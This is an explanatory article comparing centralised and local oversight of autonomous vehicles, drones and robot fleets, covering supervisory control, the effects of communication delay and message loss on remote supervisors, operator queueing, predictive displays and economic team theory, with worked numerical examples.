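# Centralised and decentralised oversight of autonomous systems: verifiable control, adaptive resilience and designs that combine them

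## What does it mean to oversee an autonomous system centrally or locally?

Overseeing autonomous systems means watching machines that choose their own actions, judging whether those actions are acceptable, and stepping in when they are not. The machines may be driverless cars, drones, spacecraft or software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction). Under centralised oversight, one supervisor receives the machines' reports and has the authority to decide or intervene. Under decentralised oversight, the machines themselves, or supervisors close to them, use local information to make decisions and correct one another. A central supervisor is easier to hold to account because decisions and their records are in one place, but central oversight depends on messages getting through. Local decision-making can continue when a communication link fails, but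 it is harder to predict.

A unit is one autonomous machine or software agent that can choose actions without a human choosing each one. Its supervisor is the person, team or program outside it that observes it and may approve, correct or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as requiring at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. A body that can monitor and evaluate but cannot intervene does not meet this definition. For example, in 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group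 had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Delays and partitions can also keep an intervention from reaching the unit in time. Delay is the time between an event at the unit and the arrival of the supervisor's response, including signal travel, queueing and the time a person takes to think. A partition is a communication failure that splits a system into parts that cannot exchange messages. At first the two look the same from the unit's side, because in both cases no reply has arrived. Designers therefore choose a waiting time after which the unit treats the link as broken, but any choice will sometimes be wrong.

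### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic account of how a distant person and a capable machine can share a job. An early work, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defined supervisory control as a situation in which a person uses a computer to help interpret what is happening and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works automatically to achieve them.

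The arrangement has two control loops, which are cycles of measuring something, comparing the result with a target, and correcting. The fast loop runs inside the machine, between its sensors, computer and motors. The slow loop runs through the person, who sees how the work is going and changes the target. Sheridan drew one computer beside the person and others beside the task, with a gap between them. Messages across the gap may be late or too few because of distance or because one station has to switch between many machines.

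The design deliberately places the delay between central decisions and local control. Someone steering a car from a picture one second old will correct a drift that has already passed, and then overcorrect the other way. If the car holds its own lane and the person only picks the street, the same delay has almost no effect.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, described a working system called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine carried out the well-defined subtasks. One program took a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical arm on the nut once, and the arm then gripped it, turned half a circle and tugged. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, turned back and tried again, without anyone having to command each turn.

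Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists the person's remaining tasks as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Planning, programming and learning happen before the machine moves or after it has finished, so a person can shape what it does even while the link to it is down.

The same division of labour lets one person supervise several machines. Under US civil rules, one person may not control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI systems in critical engineering and operations, links this rule to the attention that direct control demands. The paper contrasts the rule with a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with both communications and satellite positioning unavailable.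 A person supervising a fleet also gives different commands. In *HECTOR* (2026), a scheme for one operator and many robots, the operator adds and cancels tasks, changes priorities and revises plans instead of steering each robot.

### Who writes the rules, who decides, who can stop the machine

"Central" and "local" can describe three different powers, which people who argue about oversight often confuse. The first is the power to write the rules a unit works under. The second is the power to make each decision within those rules, which a person or a program may hold. The third is the power to stop the unit, if anyone can. Any one of these powers can be held centrally while the other two are held locally.

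In the Boeing 737 MAX, only the rules were set centrally. Boeing designed the aircraft's MCAS software, which automatically adjusted the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). The software acted on board without approval from the ground, and the pilots could override it from the cockpit. Being on board did not make up for what the pilots did not know about the software. According to the EDPS, limited transparency and inadequate training left them hesitating or struggling to override it in emergencies, and this contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

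The power to stop machines can also be centralised on its own. In *The new machinery regulation is published*, CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, summarises new EU requirements for autonomous mobile machines. The machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The machine still chooses its own movements. Suppose a contractor supervises such robots on a dozen farms from one desk, and each farmer sets the limits for his own fields. The contractor can halt every robot, but the rules and the movement decisions are still made on each farm.

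Central decisions can also be made under local rules, though this is perhaps less common. For example, a hospital could set its own rules for which corridors delivery robots may use and how fast they may travel, while the supplier's computer in another city chooses each trip and turn. Any nurse could stop a robot by pressing the red button on its casing.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives advice or authorisation to a vehicle that still drives itself, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. It also takes from earlier work the category of remote intervention, in which a person releases a vehicle to start, orders a safe stop or switches it off, without advising or driving it. An operator may therefore be able to stop a vehicle without being able to influence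 its manoeuvres.

The better-known "loop" terms are narrower. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons act under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, gives the terms much the same meanings for automated processes in general. In the table below, fully local operation means that no outside supervisor takes part while the unit works.

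| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who makes each decision | Who can stop the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The term leaves this open | A person, or the unit with a person's consent | The person, who can withhold consent to the next action |
| Human on the loop | The term leaves this open | The unit | A person watching, if the order arrives in time |
| Fully local operation | Usually the designers, in advance | The unit | The unit itself, its neighbours, or nobody |

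The loop terms also don't specify where the person is. A safety driver in the cab and an operator 200 kilometres away can both be "on the loop", but only the operator loses the power to stop the vehicle when the radio fails. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for robot fleets, addresses this by separating human supervision of each robot from supervision of the fleet and defining how problems are escalated. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, adds that "in the loop" is ambiguous because many people who use it never define which loop they mean. The terms don't specify how much supervision there is, either. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to make a difference.

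### Verifiable control and adaptive resilience

A verifiable constraint is a limit on behaviour precise enough that someone can prove or check it under listed assumptions. One example is "never exceed 10 km/h within five metres of a detected pedestrian", given assumptions about the speed sensor, the brakes and the computer. "Drive carefully" is too vague to prove or check. A verifiable constraint has the form "if the assumptions A hold, the limit L holds at every moment of every possible run".

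Control is verifiable to the extent that constraints of this kind cover the behaviour that matters. An engineer could measure this by counting how many of the system's safety requirements have a proof or a complete check, and recording how often the assumptions behind those proofs and checks fail in service. The count means little without the service record, because a proven limit on speed near detected pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

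Adaptive resilience is the ability to keep doing an acceptable job through failures and situations that the designers did not plan for. One simple measure compares performance during a disruption with normal performance:

R = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ q(t)/q₀ dt

Here q(t) is the rate of useful work at time t, q₀ is the normal rate, and T is the length of the disruption. A fleet that normally delivers 100 parcels an hour, but manages 40 in the first hour of a radio failure and 70 in the second, scores (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. Crashes and broken rules need a separate count, or a reckless fleet would score best. Engineers can only test failures they have thought of, so it is hard to measure how a fleet copes with failures nobody planned for. Testers can hide the fault from the design team or wait for records from service, but the evidence is partial either way.

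Verifiable control and adaptive resilience can conflict. A short list of permitted actions is easy to check, but it leaves a unit with no suitable response when none of them fits, and each new freedom adds cases that a proof has to cover. Some guarantees still leave room to adapt. If a delivery vehicle enforces a limit on stopping distance with its own brakes, the limit can hold on any street and without a radio, so the vehicle can choose routes freely without weakening the guarantee. Giving up resilience does not always make a system safer. A vehicle that stops wherever it loses its signal follows a rule that anyone can check, but it delivers nothing, and the rule is dangerous on a railway crossing.

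### One van and a blocked road

Suppose two people in a single control room oversee forty driverless delivery vans in one city. They are connected to the vans over the mobile phone network, which sometimes slows down or fails. Software can help them pick out the vans that need attention, a problem *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses, but each person can look properly at only one van at a time. One of the vans turns into a narrow street where a removal lorry is blocking its lane. It can get past only by crossing a solid centre line into the lane for oncoming traffic.

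Under central oversight, the van stops and sends a request with pictures, which waits in a queue until an operator looks at the scene and authorises a path round the lorry. If the messages take half a second each way, the queue 40 seconds and the operator's judgement 15, the delay is 56 seconds. The decision is recorded with a name and a time, and an investigator can later find out what the operator saw. But a cyclist may have entered the gap since the operator looked, so the van must still make some decisions itself. If the link fails before the answer arrives, the van stays where it is and the two vehicles block the street. Robotaxi fleets have had similar stoppages on a larger scale.

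Under local oversight, the van decides what to do on its own. It measures the gap, waits for oncoming cars to clear, crosses the line slowly and drives on. It may also warn nearby vans by short-range radio to take another street. It can do all this even if the main link fails. But suppose firefighters have closed the road and a hose lies across the open lane. An operator would probably recognise the hose, but the van may not. Since all forty vans run the same software, the other thirty-nine might well repeat the mistake. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause.

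One hybrid design starts from an operating envelope, the set of places, conditions and actions within which the van may decide for itself. The company might let a van cross a solid line at 10 km/h if its sensors show 100 metres of clear road and no emergency vehicles. Outside those conditions, the van requests a decision from the control room. If no answer comes within 90 seconds, it backs away to the nearest safe parking place and waits there. That stop is its minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle enters when it cannot continue its task safely. The company sets the rules centrally, the van makes routine decisions locally, and the control room can stop the van as long as the communication link works.

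Part of this envelope can be checked. Passing the lorry takes about 20 metres of driving, a little over seven seconds at 10 km/h. An oncoming car at 30 km/h covers 60 metres in that time, so 100 metres of clear road is enough, even after adding the van's own 20. At 60 km/h the car covers 120 metres, and the guarantee fails because its assumption about the car's speed was wrong. It is harder to check that the van will avoid the hose. If the fire engine is round the corner, the sensors detect a clear road and no emergency vehicles, so every condition of the envelope holds and the van drives over the hose.

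## How do delay, lost messages and overload limit a remote supervisor?

A remote supervisor works from old information, and the unit keeps moving while the supervisor's reply travels back. Lost messages and queues for a busy operator make the information older still. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people cope with these delays. Control theorists have worked out limits that apply to any supervisor, human or software.

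### Operating a machine through a delay

William Ferrell ran early experiments with mechanical arms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a doctoral thesis supervised by Sheridan (Ferrell, 1964) and an article with the same title, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965). His volunteers worked a simple arm that could move in two directions and grasp. Most adopted the same strategy without instruction. Ferrell called it move-and-wait, because the operator makes a short movement, then stops and waits for the result to come back before making the next one.

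Move-and-wait makes the total time predictable. In simplified form,

T = T₀ + N·d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the round-trip delay. A ten-second task with six waits takes 31 seconds when the delay is 3.5 seconds. Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from trials without any delay, because those trials showed how many separate movements a task needed.

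Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, extended the work to an arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs in 360 trials, half of them with the video picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. Under the delay, all three fell into move-and-wait, making a move and then waiting to see its result. The delay hindered them most in the final positioning, where a close fit needed many small moves and a wait after each. They also had trouble holding still during a wait, since breathing alone could shift the control.

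Remote drivers in traffic have to steer continuously on late pictures, whereas an operator moving a wooden block can stop and wait, so much shorter delays hurt drivers. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and still strayed further from the path. The first statistically significant decline between neighbouring delays, in both speed and accuracy, came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and levelled off at about 400. Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as a maximum allowable delay, but a plateau in the brain signals of ten people is weak grounds for a safety limit, especially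 as their driving had already got worse by then.

At shorter delays the evidence is mixed. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated town with pedestrian crossings, overtaking and traffic lights. Performance was not significantly worse at a delay of 150 milliseconds than at 50, although steering and braking were slightly sharper. Earlier work by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval on a simulated road between towns found more sharp steering at 150 milliseconds than at 50, and more again at 250. The effect at 150 milliseconds may be too small to detect reliably with 29 people. A delay of 500 milliseconds had a clear effect in a simulator experiment by Brudnak, which Musicant and colleagues summarise, cutting speed by 30% and increasing deviation from the path by 148%.

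A varying delay may be worse than a longer constant one. *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* (Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist, 2026) cites an earlier driving study in which people controlled the car better under a constant delay of 358 milliseconds than under a varying delay that averaged 98 milliseconds. A driver can learn how early to turn the wheel if the delay is always the same. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites prior work in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones, and treats this as a reason to prefer networks with predictable timing. But practice may make up for much of the variation. Beech and colleagues trained 40 simulator drivers over four weekly sessions, half with a constant delay and half with a varying one. Both groups improved, and no measure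 differed significantly between them.

Most of the volunteers in the laboratory studies were young and new to remote driving, which may limit how far the results carry over. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) covers delays of up to one second and tested nine drivers aged about 22. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote driving on real streets in Las Vegas and found that safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience.

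The vehicle's own machinery can also add to the delay (Ji, van den Boom and colleagues, 2024). In a trial over a 5G mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a steering command and the vehicle's response, partly due to the steering system. The researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a car travels about four metres at 20 km/h and more than ten metres at 50 km/h. Their judgement is based on about 250 seconds of recorded steering, so it is an engineering estimate rather than a measured accident rate.

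### What a late supervisor cannot know

Practice can teach a driver to allow for a delay, but nobody can allow for an event that has not yet shown up in the data. A simple model gives the size of this gap. Let x be a unit's deviation from where it should be, for example its distance from the centre of a lane. At each time step,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u is the supervisor's correction and w is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, with variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The number a is the growth factor. If a is above 1, the deviation multiplies at each step until someone corrects it.

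Suppose the supervisor is d steps late but otherwise ideal. They know exactly where the unit was d steps ago, they know a, and they remember every command they have sent. They can then calculate where the unit would be now if nothing had disturbed it. They cannot know the d disturbances that have struck since. The newest of these counts once, the one before it has grown by a, the one before that by a², and so on. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the variance of the supervisor's error is

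V(d) = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(d−1)) = (a^(2d) − 1)/(a² − 1)

For a = 1.2, the error variance is 1 with a delay of one step, 11.8 with five steps and 84.9 with ten. The typical error, its square root, goes from 1 to 3.4 to 9.2. Doubling the delay from five steps to ten makes the variance about seven times as large. Real supervisors do worse because their measurements are noisy and they know the value of a only roughly.

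When a is below 1, the unit corrects itself, as a car that holds its own lane does. The sum then stays below 1/(1 − a²), however late the supervisor is. For a = 0.8, this limit is about 2.8.

### How few messages are enough?

A link can also be too narrow. The data-rate theorem gives the smallest flow of information that can keep an unstable unit under control. Suppose the supervisor knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in a certain interval. During each step the interval grows by the factor a. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal parts of it, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than a. The supervisor therefore needs

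R > log₂ a bits per step

For a = 1.2 this is 0.26 bits. Each yes-or-no message halves the interval, which grows by a factor of 1.73 over three steps and more than doubles over four. One message every three steps is therefore enough, but one every four is too few.

The basic theorem assumes a linear system (one whose next state is a fixed multiple of the present one plus the correction), no disturbances and a channel that never corrupts a message. If the unit can drift in several independent ways, the designer adds the logarithms of their growth factors. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews versions for systems with random disturbances, and notes that nonlinear systems are harder because holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere become fundamentally different problems.

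Noisy channels also weaken the guarantee. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that the channel's capacity must still be at least log₂ a, but that this is not enough for every kind of stability. If the channel cannot carry even one bit with complete certainty, the probability of a large deviation can fall only slowly as its size increases, roughly as a power of the size. A supervisor on such a link should expect an occasional very large error even when the average error is acceptable.

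Messages can also go missing altogether. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, observe that for control purposes "significant delay is equivalent to loss", since data has to arrive in time to be of use. They analysed the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, when each measurement arrives with a fixed probability. For the one-dimensional unit above, the average error variance stays finite only if the probability p of losing a message satisfies

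p < 1/a²

If each message is lost with probability p, the chance of k losses in a row is p^k. The error variance after those losses is on the order of a^(2k), where a is the factor by which the error grows at each step. The product of the two shrinks as k increases only if p·a² is below 1. In one simulation with a growth factor of magnitude 1.25, the threshold was a 64% loss rate. The estimate stayed usable at 60% loss, but the error grew dramatically at 70%.

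The table gives the three limits for several growth factors.

| Growth factor a | Error variance when five steps late | Bits needed per step, more than | Loss rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6.1 | 0.07 | 91% |
| 1.2 | 11.8 | 0.26 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 45.3 | 0.58 | 44% |
| 2 | 341 | 1 | 25% |

The last two columns give the limits beyond which the error grows without bound, but a supervisor would be in trouble long before reaching them. If each message that arrives is exact, the average error variance is 1/(1 − p·a²). For a = 1.2, that is 1.2 at a 10% loss rate, 3.6 at 50% and 15.6 at 65%. A quarter of a bit per step would also be too little for a human driver, who needs video to see what is on the road. The data-rate theorem assumes an ideal code and a controller that already knows how the unit behaves.

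The loss threshold is also less abrupt than it appears. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that it depends on how error is measured. By the same reasoning as before, the average size of the error, rather than its square, stays finite up to a loss rate of 1/a, which is 83% for a = 1.2. Between 69% and 83%, the average squared error is infinite only because of rare, very long runs of losses. Whether those runs matter depends on what the unit does during them, since a warehouse robot might bump a shelf but a lorry might leave the road.

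Sinopoli and colleagues also assume that the system is linear, that the disturbances follow a bell curve and that each loss is independent of the last. Their result covers estimating the state, not steering it. Of these assumptions, independence probably fails most often in practice, since a vehicle in a tunnel loses every message until it comes out. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, therefore study a link that switches between good and bad spells. In the simplest version, where each loss makes another more likely, the chance that a bad spell continues replaces p. A link may lose only 10% of its messages overall, but if each loss has an 80% chance of leading to another, the average error variance for a = 1.2 has no limit. A supervisor who knew only the 10% figure would overrate the link. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization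 of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, drop the assumption that the supervisor knows a exactly. Their conditions combine the data rate, the loss rate and the range of possible values for a.

### Waiting for a person

Human attention is scarce, and waiting for it can take far longer than sending a message. In the example of the van behind the removal lorry, the messages took one second and the wait in the queue took 40 seconds.

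On an ordinary day, a central control room can keep waits short by sharing operators among many vehicles. Suppose that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and take 30 seconds each on average. Under standard queueing formulas, a new request waits an average of four and a half minutes for an operator who works alone and is busy 90% of the time. If seventy equally busy operators share a single queue, the average wait is about a second, because one of them is nearly always about to finish.

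A shared pool of remote operators can keep up only while it answers requests at least as fast as they arrive. Seventy operators who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 60 every minute, reaching 1,200 after 20 minutes. A new request at the back of the queue then waits 1,200/140 minutes, or almost nine. Even if demand then drops to 100 a minute, the operators need another half-hour to clear the backlog.

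A vehicle that gives up after 90 seconds, as the van did in the hybrid design, would stop getting answers much sooner. The wait passes 90 seconds once the queue reaches 210 requests, three and a half minutes into the surge. After that, operators spend their time on requests that vehicles have already abandoned, unless the software deletes them. Vehicles that resend unanswered requests make the queue even longer.

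Planning for average demand gives no protection against overload if the requests share a cause. According to Musicant and colleagues, the robotaxi company Cruise confirmed that its cars relied on human assistance about every four to five miles. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, five miles take 20 minutes, so a fleet of 2,000 such cars would send about 100 requests a minute. Seventy operators would then seem ample. If the cars ran into trouble independently, the count per minute would have a standard deviation of about 10, so a minute with 140 requests would be very rare.

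Now let the troubles be slightly related. If N cars each have a probability p of asking in a given minute, and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the variance of the number of requests is

N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

If each of N = 2,000 cars has a probability p = 0.05 of needing help, and their requests are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the number of requests averages 100 with a standard deviation of 9.7. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 44.7, so 140 requests is less than one standard deviation above the average. This effect doesn't average out in a larger fleet, because the number of pairs of cars that can need help at the same time grows with the square of the fleet size.

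A power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a district is worse than this formula predicts. Nearly every car there sends a request for help within minutes. The scenes are unusual, so each takes longer to judge, and the cut may also slow the phone network. If the handling time doubles to a minute, the 70 operators can answer only 70 requests a minute. At 200 arrivals a minute, 2,600 requests are waiting after 20 minutes, and a new request waits 37 minutes. A company could hire enough people for such an hour, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo, another robotaxi company, has had such a backlog in service.

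### What prediction can recover

The effects of delays of seconds or less are easier to reduce. A predictive display overlays the delayed picture with an estimate of where the machine is now, or where it will be when the command arrives. Sheridan (1984) describes one for mechanical arms, in which a computer draws a model of the arm over the video. The drawing responds to the controls at once, and the filmed arm follows later. If the operator stops moving for one round trip, the two coincide. For delays of one to three seconds, Sheridan reported that the display cut completion times by "50-150 percent". A cut of more than 100% is impossible, so he may have measured the saving relative to the time with the display. In that case, completion times fell by between a third and three-fifths.

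For vehicles, the gains are large when the delay is long. In Brudnak's experiment with a 500-millisecond delay, the display raised speed by 29% and reduced path deviation by 35% compared with driving without it. Given the losses he measured, drivers using the display reached about 90% of their undelayed speed but still strayed about 60% further from the path than with no delay. In a study by Dybvik and colleagues, which Musicant and colleagues also summarise, a display improved precise manoeuvring by 20% at a 700-millisecond delay but did not significantly reduce workload.

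Musicant and colleagues found no benefit from the display in their town scenario at a delay of 150 milliseconds. They attribute this to the delay being so short that it had done little harm for the display to correct. The task may matter too. An earlier experiment with similar delays found an improvement, but its drivers were following corners and lane changes at 10 km/h, with no pedestrians to watch for. A display that moves the driver's own car forward on the screen helps the driver follow a line, but not judge whether someone is about to step off the kerb.

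Newer systems use image-generating software to predict how the whole scene should look now. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) notes that developers typically built earlier systems of this sort for structured settings and had not tested how accurate the predictions stay over time in driving. A convincing predicted image could also be dangerous in a way that a late one is not, because a child who ran out after the last real frame would be missing from it and the driver would have no reason to doubt that the road was empty.

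Even perfect prediction cannot reduce the error variance below V(d), because the calculation of V(d) already assumes it. Prediction removes the confusion caused by the operator's own recent commands and by movements that a model can foresee. It cannot show what disturbances have occurred since the last message, and it gets worse when the model is wrong, for instance when the model assumes that a car has normal grip but the road is icy.

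Another remedy is to change what the supervisor sends. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni, 2023) compares a predictor that compensates for late steering commands with a method that sends the vehicle a series of positions and headings to reach. In the second method, the vehicle steers itself towards each position, so the fast control loop runs on board, as in Sheridan's supervisory control. In difficult driving scenarios, with mathematical models in place of a human driver, this method was more stable, and network delay had a negligible effect on how well the vehicle followed its path. However, a person still chooses the positions from a delayed image, so the vehicle may accurately follow a path towards a gap that has since closed.

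None of these methods helps with a request that has waited nine minutes for an operator. By then, the blocked lane may have cleared or cars may have queued behind the van, and no model of the van's own motion can predict either change.

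## When do local decisions outperform central ones?

Local decisions do better than central ones when a supervisor loses more through delay than a unit loses by seeing only its own surroundings. Economists were comparing these losses well before engineers had fleets of machines to supervise.

### Dispersed knowledge and the cost of sharing it

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. A planning office receives such facts late and as statistics, without the details that made them useful. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. But they also need to know how their choices affect everyone else, and he thought they could get this information in condensed form from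 prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users save tin without having to know why it is scarce.

The argument only partly applies to machines. Hayek's decision-makers understood what they saw, whereas the delivery van in the earlier example had the best view of the fire hose but failed to recognise it. A fleet also has no prices unless its designers build a substitute, such as an auction in which robots bid for tasks.

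Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave the question a mathematical form in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members want the same result but have different information. The designer chooses who observes what, who tells whom, and how each member should act on what they know. The value of sharing information is the best average result the team can achieve with sharing, minus the best it can achieve without sharing. Sharing is worthwhile if that value exceeds the cost of collecting, sending and using the information.

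Suppose two robots draw power from one generator. In a given hour they need x₁ and x₂ more power than usual, where both numbers follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent. The robots change their draw by a₁ and a₂, and the team's payoff is

2a₁x₁ − a₁² + 2a₂x₂ − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how much the robots get in each other's way. If each robot knows only its own need, its best rule is to draw exactly that much extra, which gives an average payoff of 2. If both robots know both needs, the best average payoff is 2/(1 − q²). Sharing therefore raises the average payoff by 0.02 when q = 0.1, 0.67 when q = 0.5 and 8.5 when q = 0.9. If the process of sharing subtracts 0.5 from that gain, it is still worthwhile at q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.1.

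Delay fits into the same calculation. Suppose a supervisor sees both needs, but late, so that the old readings have a correlation r with the present needs. If the robots simply follow orders, the average payoff is 2r²/(1 − q²). The supervisor then does better than the robots on their own only if

r² > 1 − q²

The correlation has to be above 0.87 at q = 0.5, but only above 0.44 at q = 0.9. Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot is thus strongest where conditions change fast and the units hardly affect one another. If sending messages used no resources, robots that combined their own fresh readings with the supervisor's late ones would do at least as well as under either arrangement, because they could always ignore one set of readings.

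### A break-even delay

For an unstable unit, one more step of delay can be enough to make local control better than central control. A supervisor who is d steps late has an error variance of at least V(d), which grows exponentially with d when the growth factor a is above 1. Suppose that units correct their own errors one step late, for a loss of 1, and that poor coordination among them adds 10, so local control has a total loss of 11. Suppose also that a central supervisor coordinates perfectly, so its only loss comes from delay. With a = 1.2, that loss is 7.5 at a delay of four steps and 11.8 at five, so central control has the lower loss only when the delay is four steps or fewer.

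The table gives the longest delay, in steps, at which central control is still cheaper.

| Growth factor a | If poor coordination costs 10 | If poor coordination costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any delay | Any delay |
| 1.05 | 7 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

When a = 2, raising the penalty for poor coordination from 10 to 50 allows the supervisor only one more step of delay before local control does better. When a = 0.8, the supervisor's error variance stays below 2.8, so central control does better however long the delay. Both penalties are assumed values, and in a real fleet the penalty is probably harder to measure than the delay.

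### When more links make control worse

These examples treat the delay as fixed. In many networks, it depends on how much information the designers choose to share, because messages compete for the same radio channel. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) studies networks in which each added link further delays every message.

In their model, N units try to agree on a common value while random disturbances push them apart. In the basic version the units form a ring, and each receives measurements from its n nearest neighbours on either side. Each unit then moves towards its neighbours:

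rate of change of xᵢ = −Σ kℓ·[(xᵢ − xᵢ₊ℓ) + (xᵢ − xᵢ₋ℓ)] + disturbance

The sum runs over ℓ = 1 to n, and kℓ sets how strongly the unit reacts to neighbours ℓ places away. The differences in the brackets are all τₙ old, and this delay increases with n. The quantity to minimise is the long-run variance of the units' distances from their common average.

A unit that reacts strongly to old differences overshoots. The mathematics splits the disagreement in the network into independent patterns, each with its own correction strength λ. The network is stable if and only if every pattern satisfies

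0 < λ < π/(2τₙ)

The best strength is about 0.74/τₙ. If the delay doubles, the units have to react half as strongly, and the smallest achievable variance doubles.

For the ring, Ballotta and colleagues split the total cost into two parts:

J(n) = J_network(n) + J_latency(n)

The network part falls as units receive data from more neighbours, and reaches zero when every unit receives data from all the others. The latency part rises with the delay. A sparse network therefore performs better than an all-to-all one if its network part is smaller than the reduction in the latency part. With 50 units and a delay proportional to n, the best choice was n = 2, where each unit received data from only four others. All-to-all communication corresponds to n = 24, where the delay and the latency part are both twelve times as high.

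The result depends on how fast the delay grows. When it rose with the square root of n instead, the best network had more links. If extra links add no delay, the all-to-all network is best. In a randomly connected network, the best design gave each unit information from its neighbours and their neighbours. For units with inertia on the ring, links to nearest neighbours alone worked best in one version of the model.

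"Centralised" here means, unusually, that every unit in the all-to-all network controls itself using information from all the others, so there is no command node to fail or become overloaded. The model also assumes that every message in a network has the same delay and that none are lost. The units react directly to old measurements, whereas a good remote supervisor would use prediction to compensate for the delay. Ballotta and colleagues derived the cost split exactly only for the simplest units on a ring, and relied on numerical calculations for the rest. The work shows that sharing more information can make control worse, but a designer would need to measure how delay grows in a real network before choosing the number of links.

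### What separate decision-makers lose

Avoiding delay by deciding locally has a price even when each unit is competent. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, gave the standard demonstration in 1968. Two controllers try to bring a number close to zero in two moves. In the notation of *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020), the problem is

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

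x₂ = x₁ − u₂

cost = average of k²u₁² + x₂²

The starting value x₀ is random. An early controller observes x₀ exactly and chooses an adjustment u₁, but is penalised for changing the value. A late controller chooses u₂ without penalty, but observes only a noisy measurement of the resulting value, x₁, and is not given x₀. If one supervisor made both decisions, the problem would be trivial, because it would leave x₀ unchanged, remember it and then subtract it without penalty.

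With separate controllers, the obvious approach is a linear rule, in which each move is a fixed multiple of what the controller observes. In a common test case, where k is 0.2, x₀ has a standard deviation of 5 and the noise has a variance of 1, the best linear rules have a cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen found a better rule, in which the early controller moves the number to +5 if it starts positive and to −5 if it starts negative. The late controller can almost always tell which of the two values it is despite the noise, and cancels it. The cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from the early controller's moves.

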